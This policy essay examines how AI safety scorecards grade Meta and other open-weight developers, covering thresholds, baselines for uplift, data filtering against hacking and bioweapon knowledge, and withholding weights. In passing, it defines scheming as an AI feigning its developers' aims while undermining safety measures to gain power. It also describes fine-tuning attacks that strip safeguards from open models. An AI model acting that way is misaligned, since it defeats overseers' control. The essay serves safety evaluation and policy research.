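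Besides scientific uncertainty, companies have a legal reason to keep their thresholds vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company is much more likely to be caught breaking a numerical promise than a promise to avoid "significant uplift".

### What SaferAI says about released weights

SaferAI says little about open weights. None of its 65 criteria covers whether safeguards survive fine-tuning by outsiders. In one criterion, SaferAI suggests testing a fine-tuned model, or one without refusals, in case attackers obtain the weights, but that test is meant to measure the model's capabilities rather than the durability of its safeguards.

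SaferAI gave Meta 25% for evidence that its safeguards work. It noted that Meta's promise to test those safeguards excluded models Meta might release, and asked the company to explain how the burden of proof would differ for those models.

SaferAI also noted that Meta had no process for withdrawing a model after release, "likely reflecting their open-source release approach". This was one of its reservations about Meta's pause commitment. Even if this reservation accounted for the whole cut from 75% to 50%, openness would have lowered Meta's overall score by less than one point.

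## AI Lab Watch's reading of Meta's framework, and whether the tests penalise open release

AI Lab Watch was the harshest of the three scorecards. It gave Meta 5% in July 2025, the same month that SaferAI gave Meta's framework 22%. Meta earned most of that 5% for things other than its framework.

It was also the smallest operation. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He listed actions AI companies could take to make a catastrophe less likely, looked for public evidence that they had taken them, and scored each company accordingly. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025 but has not maintained it since that September.

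AI Lab Watch showed these scores for 13 July 2025. It did not cover Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

| Category | Weight | Meta | DeepSeek | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 0% | 44% (Anthropic) |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 2% | 8% (Google DeepMind) |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 28% | 8% | 68% (Anthropic) |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0% | 0% | 12% (Anthropic) |
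| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0% | 5% (Google DeepMind) |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 0% | 0% | 35% (Anthropic) |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0% | 26% (Google DeepMind) |
| Overall | | 5% | 1% | 27% (Anthropic) |

"Scheming" here means an AI pretending to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. More than four-fifths of Meta's total comes from safety research.

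The percentages are Stein-Perlman's own judgment calls. He wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the 2025 version, he described it as mostly a collection of information. One reader reasonably asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. The gap between 1% and 44% on risk assessment is harder to dismiss than the gap between Meta's 5% and xAI's 3%, which probably means nothing.

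Stein-Perlman had complained about Meta's testing for some time. Meta's models scored low on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and Meta concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers reran the tests but let the model reason step by step and use software tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version, Meta acknowledged the missing tools as a limitation but kept the same method. This mistake is especially serious for an open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads the model can add the tools.

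### What Stein-Perlman made of the framework

Stein-Perlman posted a short reading of Meta's framework when it came out in February 2025. He noted that it contained no details on risk assessment, which left almost nothing to grade in the scorecard's largest category. Meta's next big release was Llama 4. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that Meta released the model with open weights but published no assessment of it against the framework.

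He also thought the cybersecurity thresholds were very high. The corporate break-in scenario required a model to compromise, from start to finish, a network fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. Many real networks have neither protection, and a model could badly damage them without coming near the threshold. Meta accepted something like this point in version 2, where the target network need only have security typical for its kind, but it kept the month-long standard for software flaws.

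As for the mitigations, he found them unpromising, insofar as Meta described them at all.

His overall interpretation was kinder than these complaints suggest. He took Meta to be mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that if it offered such a model through an API instead, the model would be reasonably resistant to jailbreaks. That was a considerable promise from a company that had released the weights of its Llama models. Meta never put it that plainly, but it follows fairly directly from the rule that high-risk models need effective mitigations before release, because few mitigations work on downloaded weights.

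Stein-Perlman then pointed out how Meta could avoid ever having to stop development. Under the 2025 text, a model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta chose the context. Suppose a model would let a small criminal group break into well-defended companies. Meta would have to stop development if it proposed to publish the weights, because it could not then mitigate the risk, but it could continue if it proposed to offer the model to fifty vetted customers behind heavy filters. It would not even have to adopt the filters. It could note that filters strict enough to make the model safe but nearly useless were available in principle.

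He saw the same weakness in OpenAI's framework, though it is only partly a weakness. A model that is too dangerous to publish may be safe enough for fifty customers, and a company that narrows its release plans for that reason is doing what the graders want. But the rule then limits only release, and a finished model can still be stolen, or released more widely later. Version 2 keeps the phrase about the proposed context, but it adds a route to the critical level for models that are dangerous while still in development, which does not depend on Meta's release plans.

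By later in 2025 Stein-Perlman was calling the framework more or less meaningless.

### Measuring each model against the last

His other objection was that Meta's baseline for uplift included existing AI models, so Meta could release a dangerous model if a similarly dangerous one was already available.

The difficulty appears over several releases. Suppose untrained people complete 10% of a set of harmless laboratory tasks using only textbooks and the internet, and a company counts a gain of 20 percentage points as significant uplift. Suppose also that each new model adds 8 points to the share of tasks people could complete with the previous one.

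| Release | Tasks completed | Gain over previous model | Gain over textbooks and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 26% | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 34% | 8 points | 24 points |
| 4 | 42% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 5 | 50% | 8 points | 40 points |

No release counts as significant when the company compares it with the previous model, but after five releases an untrained person can do five times as much as before. If the company had used a fixed baseline, the third release would have counted as significant. Two developers could also produce this result by taking turns, each comparing its new model with the other's last one, without either breaking its own rules.

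There is still a good argument for the moving baseline, under which a company should answer only for the risk it adds. If an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, keeping another one private protects nobody and deprives everyone else of a useful tool. A fixed baseline would also eventually forbid the release of models weaker than those already available.

The argument works when the existing model is available in the same way as the new one. Stein-Perlman's reading included that condition, because it required the older model to be similarly dangerous given how its developer had deployed it. A closed model with filters and account bans is not equivalent to the same capability in a file that anyone can modify. If it were treated as equivalent, an open-weight developer that stayed slightly behind the leaders would never count as adding risk. According to The Decoder's *Kimi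 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute has put the lag of open models at four to seven months, so such a developer would be exempt more or less permanently.

Meta used the sounder version of the comparison in 2025 for Code World Model, an open-weight coding model. It tested the model, found it weaker than other open models, and concluded that releasing it was safe. Stein-Perlman called the accompanying report Meta's best to date. But Meta had left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. He thought this was wrong, since one expert can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else.

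Readers disagreed about how strict a test the word "uniquely" set in Meta's framework. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if a small group of human experts could do the same. It also objected that a model had to possess all of the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so help with one important step would not count. Another reader concluded nearly the opposite, that almost any real uplift would be critical, because Meta defined its outcomes partly by cost and type of attacker, and any model that makes an attack cheaper puts it within reach of somebody who couldn't afford it before.

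Version 2 fixes much of this. Its cybersecurity scenarios compare costs with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", which is a fixed baseline, and its tests now include the challenge of automating a single step that currently holds attackers back. The chemical and biological scenarios have no equivalent wording. For those, a company could reasonably use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and the moving one only to decide whether withholding it would still help.

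### Criteria that open weights cannot meet

Some readers had the more basic complaint that AI Lab Watch marked companies down for being open. The deployment criteria in the original 2024 scorecard called for companies to keep their most powerful models private or offer them through an API, or at least to name a risk-assessment result that would make them stop releasing weights. Companies could then earn points for specific measures such as enforcing usage rules and checking customers' identities.

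A commenter on the launch post argued that this was a bug, because no company can consistently enforce rules or check identities once its weights are public. The commenter added that such measures weren't worthwhile anyway for the models of 2024, which posed little risk, and that a company should get full marks for deployment if it had an excellent process for assessing risk and released weights when the benefits outweighed the dangers.

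Stein-Perlman largely agreed. He said the identity-check criterion should also accept a company that showed it was prepared to introduce checks at a set threshold, provided the threshold wasn't too high. He conceded that parts of his site contradicted this principle, including a statement that the criteria required private weights. He hadn't worked on the problem because he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. One drawback of the fix, also raised in the discussion, is that a company could then earn points for a promise.

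In the 2025 version, the misuse category covers only deployments through an API, so a company that published its weights could still earn little credit there. But this had only a small effect on Meta's total. If Meta had matched the best score in both misuse prevention and security, the two categories where openness matters most, its total would have risen from about 5% to about 7%, compared with OpenAI's 17%. Microsoft and xAI also got 0% for misuse prevention.

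Mistral raised the same objection to the AI Safety Index after failing it in July 2026, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that the businesses that deploy its models decide how to fine-tune them and can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that openness guards against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

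The argument about deployers holds for a bank or a hospital, but not for the attackers that safety frameworks address. An attacker who downloads the model is the deployer, and will not build in controls against himself. Well-meaning deployers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning did this, and standard tests often failed to detect it.

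The argument about power is better. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists decentralised market control among the benefits of open weights, along with letting people use a model without sharing their data. None of the three scorecards has a good way to weigh those benefits against the risk of misuse. But the argument would justify a different grade only for releasing weights, and Mistral's F has other causes. Mistral could have published a safety framework and answered the institute's survey while still releasing its models' weights.

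### Safeguards that survive release

An open-weight developer can therefore meet most of the graders' criteria. It can publish thresholds, fine-tune its models before release to see how dangerous they could become, appoint someone with veto power, and hire an auditor. But it may not be able to make a dangerous model safe and then publish it, as the fine-tuning indicator in the AI Safety Index requires.

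The most encouraging evidence comes from removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after scanning the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. Their strictest version dropped every document with two or more such terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. Another version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

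They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of scientific text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, while the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps. They also tested fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, which matters for ordinary users. It quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

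A filtered model could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. The researchers note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could often find it without the model. The models were also small, the test was a set of questions about harmless background knowledge, and each attack took around 17 hours on two chips, whereas a serious attacker could use far more computing power.

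Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that the AI Safety Index does not grade, tried a similar approach on a frontier model in 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found its model got better at hacking as training went on, without being deliberately trained to. The skill came from security content in the general data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

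It then compared the two versions on an in-house test of turning recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version for release solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

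Filtering probably worked much less well here because hacking is mostly programming. A model can lack particular facts about pathogens and still be good at biology in general, but a model that understands complicated software well enough to repair it already has much of what it needs to attack it. Moonshot also started filtering late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a further-trained version of K3, so filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. The two scores do not show how much of the lost skill an outsider could restore by fine-tuning.

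Refusals are unlikely to make up the difference. CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI models) and the UK AI Security Institute tested the earlier K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated corporate network.

Moonshot defended the release by measuring it against a moving baseline. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier adds that it compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is weak for the reasons above. Moonshot could have made a stronger one with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% in Moonshot's own testing. The cuts took K3.1 Pro's score from above DeepSeek's to below it, so on this test,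 at least, the release gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. The case is also an example of the fourth or fifth row of the table above.

### Keeping the dangerous ones closed

The remaining option is to withhold the weights of any model above a threshold. The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Version 2 of Meta's framework would have much the same effect if Meta applies it strictly. No known safeguard reliably survives the retraining that Meta has promised to test for, so a high-risk model would stay closed. An open-weight developer could satisfy the graders with such a policy if it was willing to keep some models closed.

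Withholding a model also harms some defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Version 2 of Meta's framework partly addresses this. When a model reaches the cybersecurity threshold, Meta will consider giving access to defenders such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects, but this would leave out small organisations with old systems.

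One company's restraint also does little if another publishes an equivalent model. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as a possible weapons risk and kept closed, while DeepSeek released the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on overall benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking.

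Meta also has to keep the weights withheld. For critical models, it promises to prevent theft and tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The entry for high-risk models has no such qualification, so the written promise is weaker for the more dangerous models.
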